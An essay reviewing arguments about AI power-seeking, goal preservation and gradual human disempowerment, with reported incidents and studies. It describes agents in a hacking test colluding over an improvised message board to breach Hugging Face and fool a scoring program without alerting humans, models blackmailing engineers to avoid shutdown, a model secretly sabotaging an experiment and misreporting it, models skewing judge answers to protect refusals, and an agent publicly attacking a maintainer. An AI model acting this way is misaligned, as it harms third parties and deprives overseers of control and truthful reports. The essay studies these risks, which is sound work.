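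She also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them so that she will certainly choose the first prize. Keeping them allows two outcomes and changing them allows one. Each of the three is equally likely to be her favourite, so she keeps her desires two times out of three. Gallow considers keeping one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of things that most agents would seek.

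The remaining bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, she waits four times out of five. The arithmetic is the same as for the off switch. Gallow accepts it, but he denies that it shows a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death, and face the same choice again if she survives. She is more likely to play, because playing leads to more choices, and a machine with random desires may not mind dying. Similarly, getting rid of people might leave her with fewer choices, since other agents often force decisions on us.

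Gallow's random desires are odd, though. A machine that wants paperclips likes a world with a million paperclips about as much as a world with a million and one, and likes both much more than a world with none. Sia might love the world with a million and hate the one with a million and one. Her desires almost never have the kind of pattern that would make steel or electricity steadily useful to her. Bostrom's examples all have such a pattern, but anyone who assumes one is no longer arguing from ignorance about the machine's goals and has to explain why training would produce it. Thorstad similarly concludes that arguments about power-seeking need real assumptions about how machines work and what they want.

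### Ranking positions by power

The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks there is still some truth in the idea that most agents would want power. He defines a *lottery* as a probability for each possible final outcome, and says a position gives an agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of lotteries. He assumes that agents maximize expected utility, although he doubts the usual argument that capable machines must do so. He also assigns their utilities at random, without favoring any outcome or ruling out any set of preferences, except that the agents almost never value everything equally.

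Suppose such an agent has to choose between two positions. Tarsney calls a ranking of positions *weakly convergent* if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower one, *strictly convergent* if it is always more likely to choose the higher one, and *absolutely convergent* if it chooses the higher one with probability 1. He then tests four ways of ranking positions by power.

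| The more powerful position offers | Convergence |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and some more | Strict |
| Every lottery the other offers, with room to shift the odds further in every direction | Absolute |
| Every lottery the other offers and some more, once we swap some outcomes for others | Weak |
| The same after swapping, with room to shift the odds further in every direction | Strict |

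Survival roughly fits the top row, because a surviving machine can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. Suppose the machine with the off switch can stay on and still shut down later. It then has a reason to stay on in three cases out of four and is indifferent in the other. If it tosses a coin when it is indifferent, it stays on seven times out of eight. Free information also fits the top row, since an agent can always ignore it.

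All-purpose resources such as money come closer to the second row. Suppose a machine wants to influence which of three bridge designs a city adopts. With a small budget, it can raise the chance of any one design to 50%, leaving the others at 25% each. With a large budget, it can reach 80%, leaving the others at 10% each. Unless the machine is indifferent among the designs, it does better with the large budget. To get that budget, a machine that likes only one design would accept up to a 37.5% risk of ending up with a design it considers worthless. A machine that likes two designs equally and the third not at all would accept only about 17%.

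However, agents do not always prefer to have more options, which is why the third row gives only weak convergence. In Tarsney's example, an agent can either accept a single lottery or choose between two others. The single lottery gives a 1/2 chance of outcome A, 1/3 of B and 1/6 of C. Of the other two, one gives a 1/3 chance of A and 1/2 of B, the other gives a 1/6 chance of A and 2/3 of B, and both give a 1/6 chance of C. The second position offers more options, but both make B more likely and A less likely than the single lottery does. Any agent that prefers A to B will therefore take the single lottery, and a random agent is as likely to prefer A as B.

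Some positions can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are four bridge designs. A veto lets the machine strike out one design, leaving the other three with equal chances. A campaign lets it raise one design's chance to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

| | Veto | Campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Fussy machine, which likes only one design | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Easy-going machine, which dislikes only one design | 1 | 5/6 |

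The numbers are each machine's chance of getting a design it likes. The fussy machine prefers the campaign, and the easy-going one prefers the veto. Tarsney uses pairs of this kind to prove that no complete ranking of positions can be even weakly convergent. A complete ranking has to put one of the two positions at least as high as the other. But random agents will nearly always choose the campaign if most of them are fussy, and the veto if most are easy-going, so we have to know something about their goals to predict the choice.

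Real choices usually involve trade-offs of this kind, so knowing which options give a machine more power in Tarsney's sense will often be little help in predicting what it will do. He thinks it helps more when the machine has a good chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. A machine that could pick the bridge itself would have no use for a veto or a campaign. No agent of the kind he describes would prefer another position to absolute power, and nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. His results are much less useful for prediction in a world like ours, where even the strongest have rivals and seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

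Even a machine that could gain absolute power might not try. Suppose it values absolute power at 1 and a failed attempt at 0. If it expects 0.9 from carrying on as it is, it will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90%. If it expects only 0.1, a chance above 10% is enough. A machine that is easy to satisfy is therefore safer than one that isn't, even if both would like more power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the related point that a state that seeks power won't necessarily obliterate its competitors, because it may care at least a little about their people.

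Someone can also have Tarsney's kind of power without taking it from anyone else. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would accept whatever toppings another suggested, all of them have absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes scarce when people want different things and won't give way. A machine that wanted a universe of paperclips would have this kind of conflict with people, but Tarsney does not argue that real machines will have goals like that. He leaves open whether training will make them dislike power or use it well. But he thinks that if training didn't change the default, even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

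### Extreme resources compared with what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin objects that Bostrom's argument leaves out a comparison. Whether an act promotes a goal depends on what the agent would otherwise do. Suppose a job applicant will get the job if he writes to the department head or the dean, but not if he writes to the college president. Writing to the dean promotes his goal compared with writing to the president, but not compared with writing to the department head.

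Whether a reason to do something is alarming depends on the alternative. A man called Brett is more likely to get almost anything he wants by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison, but this is a reason to fear him only if he is likely to have to choose between the two. Sharadin applies the same reasoning to resources. Almost any goal gives a machine a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none, but machines will rarely have only those two options, and people could give them a basic income to make sure they have others. The more alarming claim, that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones, is false. A person who wants a stick of gum needs only a dollar, so a million dollars would not help, and a person who wants to be middle class should avoid having a million.

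A defender of Bostrom might say that the million dollars does help a little, since the shop could be shut and the machine might need to persuade its owner to open it. More computers would slightly help Minsky's theorem-proving machine in the same way. But trying to get the million could lower the machine's chance of getting the gum. Suppose that it has a 99.9% chance of getting the gum with its dollar, while trying to seize a million carries a 1% risk that someone switches it off first. The machine will then spend the dollar. If the risk were only one in a million, seizing the money might be the better choice. Sharadin's examples are therefore most reassuring about machines that would have trouble seizing anything.

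Sharadin also considers the view that an act promotes a goal if it makes the world more like what the goal describes. On this view, gathering energy wouldn't by itself promote the goal of counting grains of sand, because it doesn't get any grains counted. But the view doesn't help much in predicting behaviour, since people who want to get onto a roof buy ladders even though buying a ladder doesn't put them there. As Sharadin notes, defenders of this view usually also take probability into account, and then the comparison between acts is needed again.

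The hardest cases for him are open-ended goals, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, because a machine could always use more computers for that. He replies that nobody has shown that most possible goals are open-ended. But the goals that matter are those that people give machines or that training produces, and a firm might well tell a machine to earn as much as it can. Sharadin's better reply is that having extreme resources may help with such a goal even though trying to get them does not. Trying to get extreme resources is harder than trying to get moderate ones, and it can fail in worse ways. How much this protects people depends on how likely the machine is to fail, as it does in Tarsney's case of near-absolute power.

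### Whether a machine would guard its goals

Bostrom's list also includes keeping one's goals, and he relies on this when he argues that nobody could talk a paperclip maximizer out of its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), a person is instrumentally rational insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. Suppose a machine wants paperclips on Monday and drops that goal for stamps on Tuesday. On Monday it does all it can to make paperclips. On Tuesday it makes none, but it no longer wants any, so it seems that it never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time.

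This works well if the goal fades. It is less convincing if the machine decides to change its goal, because, on Bostrom's reasoning, it judges the change by the goal it still has. The same is true if someone else plans to make the change. If an engineer is coming at five o'clock to rewrite the machine's goal, the machine still has that goal at four and could lock the door to keep the engineer out.

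A commenter in a discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* asks whether the dispute is only about words. The commenter fears a machine that wants something incompatible with human values the way Gandhi wanted to avoid murder. Like the person in Bostrom's example who turns down the pill, Gandhi would presumably have refused to become a killer, whether or not rationality required it. A machine that chooses whatever leads to the most paperclips would stop people from changing its goal for a similar reason. Southan, Ward and Semler may be right that a machine could let its goals change without being irrational, but to reassure people, they would also have to show that engineers are likely to build machines that do so.

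### From ordinary misalignment to catastrophe

Many people infer Thorstad's third claim from the expectation that AI systems will be misaligned. Thorstad thinks this inference fails to distinguish between very different degrees of misalignment. A machine that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. To seek humanity's disempowerment, a machine would have to give that outcome far too little negative weight, or value something else so much that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the loss. He calls the latter *rapid swamping*. For example, if a machine counts human disempowerment as −1,000 and each paperclip as 1, 1,001 extra paperclips outweigh it.

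The many faults researchers have found in training are much less dramatic. One system, rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view, learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad argues that many of these systems were very simple, and that systems trained on a wider range of situations make fewer errors of this kind. He says none of the known examples comes close to the misalignment a catastrophe would require.

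He is right that imagining a cleverer machine isn't enough to show that the goal of filling a bucket could lead to a world war. But a small mistake in a goal can have large consequences. The machine that counts each paperclip as 1 would be harmless if further paperclips mattered less and less to it, so that their total value could never exceed 500. A designer could easily leave out that limit. Even the preference for green tea is harmless only if the machine can eventually have enough tea.

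Thorstad also offers evidence from GPT-4o, a chatbot he describes as far from the best available. Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the same aim, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect people with tumours, it refused, explaining that its goal was to save lives and end suffering. It also rejected the idea of collecting keys without opening chests.

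These answers are good evidence against the fear that a machine built on a language model would be too literal-minded to see what is wrong with the tumours. A newer model would probably answer at least as well, so the chatbot's age does not weaken this point. But the answers reveal little about a system's goals, because a system with terrible goals could give them too. Suppose that one model in ten has a goal that would lead to catastrophe. Suppose also that, when asked about such a plan, safe models refuse it 99% of the time and dangerous models refuse it 95% of the time, because they can predict which answer people want to hear. A refusal then lowers the probability that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 9.6%.

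Thorstad's chatbot was also answering questions about an imaginary situation, with nothing to gain and no means of infecting anyone. Developers now give language models tools and leave them to work for hours. The model that moved the customer records overnight might well have answered, if asked that afternoon, that it would never use an administrator's password without permission. The behavior of such agents when something blocks them from finishing a job, including in recent incidents, is a better test of Thorstad's case than what a chatbot says it would do.

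## What the conduct of today's AI agents shows

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing the agents' hacking skills in what it believed was a closed environment, and nobody had told them to attack anyone. Unlike Thorstad's chatbot, the agents had a real task to finish and the means to act.

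### The Hugging Face incident

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must retrieve a hidden code from a piece of software by using one particular flaw in it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may have no solution. Agents that were stuck went outside the test to look for help. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

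OpenAI let three outsiders investigate its agents' behavior: two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents found an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Between 8 and 13 July, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

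The agents had quickly worked out how to produce the hidden codes without solving the tasks. But they had also read the paper that describes the test, and concluded that a scoring program would check the record of their actions and fail them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face to learn about that program so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so they could have handed in the codes at the start and passed.

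Wijk and colleagues had AI systems sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack in its busiest hour. 97 agents cited getting the scoring program or information about it, 89 cited getting solutions or records of earlier attempts, 66 cited getting passwords and access that might be useful more generally, and 21 cited helping other agents. None of the listed reasons was a complaint about OpenAI or about how people treat machines. The investigators did not have time to check this sorting in detail.

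What the agents wrote contradicts early suggestions that they had not understood what they were doing. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI "didn’t know it was hacking", but Wijk and colleagues found agents writing that Hugging Face was outside their task and asking whether the attack was ethical. One decided to go on, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". A few refused to take part. None alerted a human, and only a handful even considered it. Fortune also reported a Hugging Face employee's view that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things", which may be right.

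### Revolt, misaligned goals or neither

Rebels must have interests of their own, but if these agents had any, many showed little concern for them. Some ran experiments to find out how the scoring worked, for the benefit of the other agents, even though this was likely to ruin their own chances or end their run. One volunteer went ahead when a coordinating agent asked it to accept "permadeath". Another hesitated to give up its remaining time, but agreed after a fellow agent urged it to keep its promise, saying the result would save hundreds.

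The agents were working together to pass an exam, so they were more like students sharing answers than rebels. Someone could still cite this solidarity as a sign of revolt, since rebels need it too.

A smaller incident looks more like a grudge. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes how an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who maintained a widely used programming library, after he rejected code it had submitted. A person who did this would probably be angry. But Lynch and colleagues describe the attack as an attempt to make him reverse his decision, which explains it without assuming that the agent was angry.

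Misaligned goals fit the Hugging Face case better. OpenAI wanted the agents to attempt each task honestly, but they tried to pass by any means they could find. OpenAI traces this partly to training. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a program but found a way to copy the original. It received a high reward, which made it more likely to do such things again. OpenAI groups this behavior with that of the boat that circled for points.

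Yet the agents took on goals from other agents, whereas Bostrom's paperclip maximizer would resist any attempt to change its goal. One agent had reasoned that it should not harm real systems outside the test. Then another agent posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if someone had given it permission. OpenAI lists this readiness to adopt each other's goals as one of four causes, along with cheating for reward, persistence at impossible tasks and unauthorized communication.

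The incident can also be blamed mostly on the circumstances. OpenAI's technical report calls it an "outlier scenario" in which impossible tasks, very long runs and messages from other agents coincided. When OpenAI later repeated tests of this kind with the instructions and software it uses in its public products, the tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. There were human failures too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that the company missed several signs or did not act on them. An internal team had seen agents using a message board in late May, and in late June on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop a run in which it had happened again.

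These failures explain why nobody stopped the agents, but not why the agents tried. "Outlier" describes the opportunity more accurately than it describes how the agents responded. Only about 1,200 agents out of tens of thousands found the board, but more than 90% of the 533 active on it during the main part of the attack quickly joined in.

The independent investigation also has weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had too much text to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They noticed that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and warn that it may have made the agents look better than they were. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question of whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, the question that matters most for predicting a takeover.

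### Staged conflicts

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of what it called agentic misalignment. Researchers placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, as agents with access to a firm's systems. Some of the models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, and in one version of the test an early Claude model did so in 65% of runs. This looks like the self-preservation that Bostrom predicted, or even the start of a revolt.

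*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) offers a less dramatic explanation. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats in which it had no tools. When the model faced an unfamiliar situation, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way stories about AI usually go. Two findings support this explanation. Misconduct was more common when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. It became less common after the researchers trained the model on made-up stories about well-behaved AIs, even though the stories were not about blackmail. Training on such stories and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

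If Kutasov and colleagues are right, some AI agents threatened their engineers partly because they had learned from a century of stories like Čapek's. That would hardly help the engineers, since an agent that acts out a blackmail plot with real emails is still blackmailing someone. But a habit learned from fiction should be easier to train away than a drive that comes from having goals at all.

The way developers train this misbehaviour away makes a difference. Training on thousands of examples in which an AI simply declined to misbehave lowered the average rate of misbehaviour over three such tests only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also gave good reasons lowered it to about 3%. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have had perfect scores on Anthropic's test. However, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios that closely resembled the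 test. Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing people, but in situations unlike its training it still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 did. A model can therefore get a perfect score because it trained on similar scenarios, and still misbehave in other situations.

In the summer of 2026, Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in models from six companies. One AI system ran each scenario 20 times with each model, and another classified the results. In one scenario, the model works at an AI laboratory and has to run an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on its own states. It learns from office messages that it has already objected twice and been overruled. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. In the run Lynch and colleagues describe most fully, it reported that all had gone well and admitted the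 sabotage only when questioned directly. In another eight runs, it interfered but told the team. Only one of the other eleven models acted secretly, and only once, though most interfered openly in some runs.

Of the experiments, this one comes closest to a revolt, because the machine acted to protect another machine's interests against people. But the researchers had written the objection into the model's history, and they had adjusted the scenario over many attempts to bring out misconduct. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini's output mentioned that it might be in a test. Twenty runs is also a small sample. A model that sabotages one experiment in ten would have about a 12% chance of completing 20 runs without sabotage.

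### Reading intentions into behaviour

In the 1970s many scientists believed that apes were learning human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe, who knew some sign language, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee called Nim, until he recorded the training sessions and found that the trainers had been cueing Nim without realizing it. One of Nim's "sentences" was 16 signs long but only repeated a demand for an orange.

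In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues see the same mistakes in research on *scheming*, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They object that this research relies on striking anecdotes, lacks control conditions, describes models in mental terms, and doesn't say what a more mundane explanation would predict. In one experiment they discuss, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs", then let it discover that its developers wanted something else and that it could switch off their oversight. A model that switches off the oversight may simply be following the instruction. The critics, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, want better evidence because they take AI's possible danger to humanity seriously.

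Their criticism applies to the sabotage scenario, where the office messages are a strong cue, although Lynch and colleagues do give counts and compare models. It applies less well to the Hugging Face incident, because nobody at OpenAI was hoping for an attack and the agents had instructions to use only the intended flaw. The agents may still have explored and worked together more simply because training had rewarded both, much as Nim kept signing until he got his orange. That would explain the conduct without making it less dangerous, and a habit of finding a new route whenever the old one closes is hard to distinguish from a goal in Dennett's sense.

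To support their doubts about stated reasons, the critics cite experiments in which researchers slipped a model a hint, and it mentioned the hint in only 20 to 30% of the cases where it had relied on it. An agent's "OH MY GOD" is therefore poor evidence of excitement, but the absence of any written grievance is also weaker evidence than it seems that the agents had none. Their actions provide a useful check. The agent that had handed out many of the assignments seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face once the attack turned up nothing that would help it pass. A machine that wanted revenge, or power over a company for its own sake, would be unlikely to do that.

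One experiment by Lynch and colleagues comes close to what the critics ask for. They collected 18 records in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on moral grounds, and asked other models whether it had complied. The right answer was always "no". Using the same records each time, the researchers told the judges in one condition that developers would use a "no" to train such refusals out of future models, and in another that developers would use a "yes" to do this. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 85.6% of the time when told that a "no" would be used for this training, and 16.7% when told that a "yes" would be. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 74.4% and 3.3%.

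The stated consequence must have made the difference, whether or not "motive" is the right word for it. Under a stricter definition of compliance, Mythos Preview's error rate in the first condition fell to 6.7%, mostly because it then declined to answer. Models from other companies did this much less, but the researchers had chosen subjects that Claude models tend to react to strongly, such as mass surveillance, so the comparison between companies is not very informative. Unlike the Hugging Face attack, this behaviour resembles the goal-guarding that Bostrom described. Models may hold on to what training has taught them to treat as moral, while remaining easily swayed about what their current task is.

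### Systematic and erratic failure

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether capable models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by taking actions that serve no goal. They divide a model's error into *bias*, which is the same on every attempt, and *variance*, which changes between attempts. If the right answer is 100, a model that always outputs 110 has only bias, while one that outputs 90 half the time and 110 the other half has only variance. Both have an average squared error of 100. *Incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

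In every task and frontier model measured, failures became more incoherent the longer the model spent reasoning and acting. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less so in others. The growing incoherence counts against a patient plot, which needs a very long series of actions that all serve one end. The fraud scenario in the work of Lynch and colleagues fits the pattern, since neither loyalty nor honesty explains everything GPT-5.5 did in it. In 13 of 20 runs, the model altered company records in ways that could hide evidence against a founder who had paid himself from the firm's money. In another run, it warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop.

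Variance can make up a growing share of a model's error while the systematic part stays the same size. If the squared bias stays at 100 while the variance grows from 100 to 300, incoherence rises from 50% to 75%. If 100 such models make independent errors and someone averages their answers, the variance falls from 300 to 3 and the bias does not change, so incoherence drops to about 3% and nearly all the remaining error is systematic. Agents on a message board do not average their actions, but they can get a similar effect by passing on what works and dropping what doesn't. OpenAI says that the swarm "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Its members quarrelled and got in each other's way, but for days they kept up an attack that probably none of them could have managed alone.

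### From a failed test to a takeover

The incident shows that a machine with a narrow task can do more than narrow harm. The agents were only trying to pass a test, but two thirds of those in the sample sought access that could be useful for almost any goal. A commenter on Planned Obsolescence, the blog of one of the investigators, wrote that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding things and influencing the examiner became useful ways to do that. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale. In Thorstad's terms, it supports the claim that many agents will pursue some power, but not that they will pursue enough to disempower humanity. Some limits held even during the attack. One agent decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, and another vetoed a plan to obtain data by emailing the data's owner from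 a hacked account.

Goldstein left open how AI systems with different jobs could act as one side. More than 50 of these agents were working together within a few hours of the first message, and they soon had team leaders, rules for vetoes and a way of signing messages to prevent impersonation. But nearly all were copies of one model, facing the same examiner, and OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in other settings. It would be much harder for a bookkeeping program and a military drone to find a shared goal.

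Testers designed or selected these tests to be hard, so the rates in them don't measure the risk in ordinary use. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction suggests that the rate outside the tests is far lower. But a low rate is less reassuring when there are very many agents. If the share of runs in which agents try to break out under such pressure fell from 10% to 0.1%, a million such runs would still produce about a thousand attempts.

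The evidence is weakest for the treacherous turn. A machine waiting for its moment would have stayed inside the test to earn its makers' trust. These agents broke the rules while people could still stop them, and wrote down what they were doing as they went. They tried hard to deceive the scoring program, and about 7% of the records investigators examined contained small forgeries, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that the agents tried to deceive people. The attack therefore gives no support to the idea that these models were plotting, though it can't rule out that other models are.

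Carlsmith hoped for warning shots, and OpenAI has used that phrase for this incident. The investigator's post on Planned Obsolescence calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That is a guess, but there is a reason for it. People could reconstruct the attack because the agents reasoned in readable words and made little attempt to hide that reasoning. If future agents tried as hard to hide from their overseers as these did to hide from their examiner, people would get much less warning.

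## Gradual loss of control without a plan to seize it

People could lose control of their future even if every AI agent followed its instructions and hid nothing. *Gradual disempowerment*, published by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, warns that AI could disempower humanity or drive it extinct even if developers stopped AI systems from seeking power. Tests for deception or sabotage would not detect this danger, because the systems would be doing neither.

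People might gradually lose control in two ways. AI could do harm in many places until society breaks down, or society could keep running, perhaps better than ever, but have less and less use for people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) calls both gradual loss of control. It defines the risk as a build-up of smaller disruptions until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. But its example is an economy in which AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford to survive, which could happen without any critical event. The difference matters in practice because emergency generators would help a society that was breaking down, but not people whom a working society no longer needed.

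### Damage that builds up

Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes it to collapse permanently. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each greenhouse gas emission seems minor.

The event that triggers a collapse may matter less than what came before it. Suppose a society can't recover once its damage passes 100 points on some scale. AI failures and abuses add 10 points a year, and each year people repair a fifth of the existing damage. The damage levels off at 50, where yearly repairs equal yearly harm. A blackout that adds 30 points raises it to 80, and the society recovers. Now suppose that people trust each other less and repair only an eighth of the damage each year. The damage levels off at 80, and the same blackout raises it to 110. The society would have survived the blackout if people had still been repairing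 damage at the earlier rate, though an inquiry might blame the blackout.

Kasirzadeh illustrates her hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. Personalized propaganda and faked recordings have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into internet-connected mirrors and refrigerators to steal identities, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. A universal basic income has fallen short, partly because companies resist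 the taxes needed to fund it.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and people riot. Years of disinformation have divided them so deeply that order is hard to restore. Errors in AI systems spread the disruption to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organize a global response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

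Kasirzadeh says this differs from the decisive hypothesis in where the disruption comes from, how it spreads and how it becomes a catastrophe. In the paperclip story, one superintelligence causes all the disruption, while in her scenario many AI systems each cause local trouble. The superintelligence can reach every important part of society, but ordinary systems affect particular parts, so a faulty trading program harms the markets and a faked speech harms an election. The superintelligence also gains power quickly and without setbacks, because every computer it acquires helps it acquire more, whereas the disruptions in her scenario strengthen one another slowly, perhaps with partial recoveries.

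No machine in the scenario is trying to take power, but the catastrophe isn't entirely an accident. Kasirzadeh describes the cyberattack as orchestrated but doesn't say by whom. If a government or a criminal gang launched it, human malice would have triggered the catastrophe, and years of smaller harms would explain why the attack was fatal.

The hardest claim to establish is that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic, which began in one region and quickly disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to think that a collapse would spread, but a poor reason to think that nobody would recover, since the world economy recovered from the pandemic. In her scenario, the wars and pathogens are more likely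 than the blackouts to make the damage permanent.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and that researchers should study it with simulations. Until they do, nobody knows how quickly the damage adds up or how much of it people can repair, which together determined the outcome in the example above.

### Institutions that no longer need people

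Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose its influence without anything breaking down. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and other large social systems serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people's work and thought.
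3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people will have less influence of both kinds.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. When one system stops serving people, it makes the others worse.
6. If this goes far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive, which would be an existential catastrophe.

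The second step is the most original. A government that wants tax revenue has a reason to keep its people healthy and educated, whether or not it cares about them. People can easily overlook this protection because they have never lived without it.

In an invented country called Calder, companies begin to replace their staff with AI, which does the same work for less. A haulage firm that keeps its human planners has to charge more, and loses customers to a firm that uses AI. As households lose their wages, they buy less, so companies make fewer things for them and more for one another and the government, such as computers and power stations. Managers also hand decisions over to AI, because waiting for a person to approve every contract slows the company down.

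After thirty years, Calder's government collects twice as much tax, but very little of it depends on wages. The figures are in billions of crowns.

| | Before AI | Thirty years later |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly tax from wages and what workers spend | 70 | 10 |
| Yearly tax from companies | 30 | 190 |
| Tax lost if everyone strikes for a month | 8.3 | 0.8 |
| Extra yearly tax if better schools raise wages by 5% | 3.5 | 0.5 |

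Before AI, a month-long general strike stops the companies as well, so the government loses a month's revenue, about 8% of the year's total. Thirty years later, the companies keep running during a strike, and the government loses 0.4%. If the better schools cost 2 billion a year, the government could afford them more easily than before, but it no longer has a financial reason to build them because they no longer pay for themselves.

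Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to those of rentier states, which live on income from resources such as oil and depend less on taxing their citizens. Norway shows that a government can stay democratic while earning a great deal from oil. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to teach its children and serve in its army. If AI also did that work, a government would have less to fear from teachers who walked out or soldiers who refused an order. We therefore can't tell from Norway what would happen if a government hardly needed its citizens for anything.

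People in Calder can still vote, so they could elect a party that promised to build the schools anyway. But how they vote depends partly on their culture, and by now AI systems write most of the news and songs. Many people's closest companion is a program, and companies can test thousands of versions of a message and keep the ones that work best. As a result, people have less and less part in forming their own opinions.

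Suppose a party proposes to tax the AI companies and pay every citizen a yearly dividend. The companies spend part of their profits on a campaign against it. The news programs, which depend on the companies for advertising, say the tax will drive business abroad. Ministers ask their AI advisers, which correctly predict that revenue would fall the following year. Parliament rejects the tax, the companies grow, and they have more to spend the next time someone proposes the tax. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people might hope to use the state and culture to protect their place in the economy, but that growing economic power can shape both.

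Human ownership of the AI companies is a serious answer to the economic part of the argument, because the profits would go to people. If every citizen of Calder had an equal share, nobody would need wages, and the government would still have citizens with money to tax. Pensioners already live on savings and investments without working. But most people own very little, and those who do own shares rely on courts and police to protect their property. Pensioners can count on this protection partly because the courts and police are staffed by people who expect to grow old themselves.

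People can also own a company without controlling what it does. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this point in 2019 in *What failure looks like*, an important forerunner of the argument. He imagines investors who try to use their growing profits to affect the world, but whose advisers only manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. The investors lose real influence even as they grow richer on paper.

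Christiano argues that machine learning is much better at goals that are easy to measure, so it will make people better at getting what they can measure while their other goals fall behind. Suppose that Calder's police use an AI system to reduce the number of reported crimes. It can do so by preventing crimes or by making them harder to report. If the second way is easier, the figures will improve without the streets becoming safer. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measures, but eventually the whole arrangement becomes too complicated for them to correct. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

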